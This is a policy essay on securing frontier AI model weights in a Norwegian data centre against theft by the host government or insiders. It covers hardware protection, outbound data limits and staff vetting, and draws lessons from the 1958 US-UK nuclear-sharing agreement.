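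Physical attack remains the weak point of protected hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, manufacturers have favoured designs that hardly slow the computer down, even when that meant giving up resistance to physical attacks. Customers therefore still have to trust the data centre to guard the machines. Thiergart and colleagues likewise note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart's team wants chips with tamper protection, but this takes years to develop.

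In some recent research, a machine must also prove that it is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. This should stop a spy from obtaining the weights by taking a chip to a laboratory. It helps less when the government that wants the weights also controls who enters the data centre.

The host government needs to break into only a small part of the site, because one copy of the model is enough. A 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about seven Nvidia Rubin chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 of these chips at Narvik from 2027. If they all served one model of that size, they could hold about 4,000 copies.

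**Outbound limits.** *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. But any limit must leave room for the answers sent to customers. If the Norwegian site sends 10 million people 2,000 tokens each per day, at about four bytes per token, that is 80 gigabytes a day. A thief who secretly used 5 percent of that traffic would need 500 days to copy a 2-terabyte model.

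Ordinary text generally compresses much better than weights, so the developer can compress the model's answers and lower the limit without cutting off its customers. If compression reduced the answers to a tenth of their size, the limit could fall to 8 gigabytes a day, and the same theft would take almost 14 years. The paper also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, in which they would only answer short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text.

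These limits are effective against a remote spy, including an allied one, because nobody can memorise or dictate terabytes of numbers, but they don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting for staff. The top levels include interviews with the employee and their referees. They also propose that two people approve critical operations. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. American rules for building secure rooms abroad go further. *ICS 705-1* provides for guards who are American citizens with Top Secret clearances, and for technicians to watch the construction when the builders aren't cleared.

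A developer could copy some of these security measures in Norway, but American guards have no right to keep out Norwegian police. The Pentagon's building code for secure facilities, DoD (2023), makes construction abroad subject to agreements with the host nation. Vetting staff also does little to protect against a legal order, since honest technicians may be more likely to obey it.

Replacing local staff with Americans could also create a political problem. CNAS (2026) warns that governments won't find an American offer of sovereignty credible if it leaves no room for local participation. Norway may be less willing to host a building its own citizens can't enter.

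### The 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain

The United States has shared secrets more dangerous than model weights with an ally. American and British scientists built the first atomic bombs together, but Congress largely ended the sharing in 1946. In 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. Despite this serious leak through Britain, the two governments agreed in July 1958 to share nuclear secrets again.

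Under the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), each government would share only while both belonged to a common defence arrangement, and only if it judged that sharing would not create an "unreasonable risk" to its own security. This standard allows some risk in sharing with a close ally and leaves the government that holds the secret to judge how much is too much, which is closer to deciding case by case than to trusting Britain with everything.

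Several of the agreement's conditions would suit model weights. The recipient could use the information only for defence plans in both countries' interests, unless they agreed on a civil use. It could not lower its security standards below their level when the agreement began. The government that shared a secret could specify which categories of people could see it. The recipient could not pass it to another country without permission, unless the original owner had already given that country the same information.

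The agreement ruled out transfers of complete atomic weapons, but the United States agreed to let Britain buy one nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. These distinctions are hard to apply to AI. Someone with a bomb design still has to obtain uranium and build the bomb, but a file of weights is both the information and very nearly the finished product. A reactor also needs new fuel from its supplier, while a copied model keeps working without its developer, although it gradually becomes outdated.

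Britain also differed from Norway because it had already tested atomic and hydrogen bombs. The agreement refers to the "substantial progress" that both countries had made. Sharing improved an existing arsenal and let each country learn from the other. Norway has no frontier model to offer in exchange, so giving its government a copy of the weights would create a capability that the country didn't have.

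The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't require either side to return or destroy what it has learned. Either government could end the exchange of information with a year's notice, but only after ten years and then at five-year intervals. That schedule would be too slow for AI models, which lose much of their value within two years.

The agreement has been amended but is still in force. It is good evidence that allies can share extremely sensitive technology under strict rules for decades. But Britain also depended on continued American help, so the agreement's duration doesn't show that the written rules alone would have been enough.

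### An agreement for the Norwegian site

An agreement with Norway could be more modest, because the developer would place weights in the country without giving the government a copy. Norway could promise to tell the US government before searching the site, to let the developer delete its models and remove its equipment at any time, and not to order anyone to copy the weights. It could also promise never to pass on anything it obtained by accident or in a criminal investigation.

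Norwegian ministers could probably make most of these promises for their own departments, but they would need parliament to change the powers of courts and police. Inspections of the building and its records would bring the arrangement a little closer to the credible regime that Anthropic describes, though inspectors could not prove that no copy existed elsewhere.

For the released model, this may not matter much. Keeping the keys in California, protecting the hardware and limiting outbound data would stop the easier thefts. A government that attacked the chips would get a model it could have rented. The agreement would mainly protect the developer against a sudden legal order.

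The unreleased model's security would depend much more on Norway's restraint, because technical precautions are weakest against the kind of access a host has. The developer should keep that model at home while it has room there. If a shortage of American electricity eventually forced the developer to do research abroad, it would need a site designed for the purpose. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add the strongest protections to a building at short notice.

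A common standard would help the developer and the host agree on what to build. IAPS complained that none existed for AI data centres. NIST, the American standards agency, has since published a first draft of security recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A draft won't make a building designed to serve customers safe for an unreleased model within two months, so the night-time experiments in this example would have to stay in Texas.
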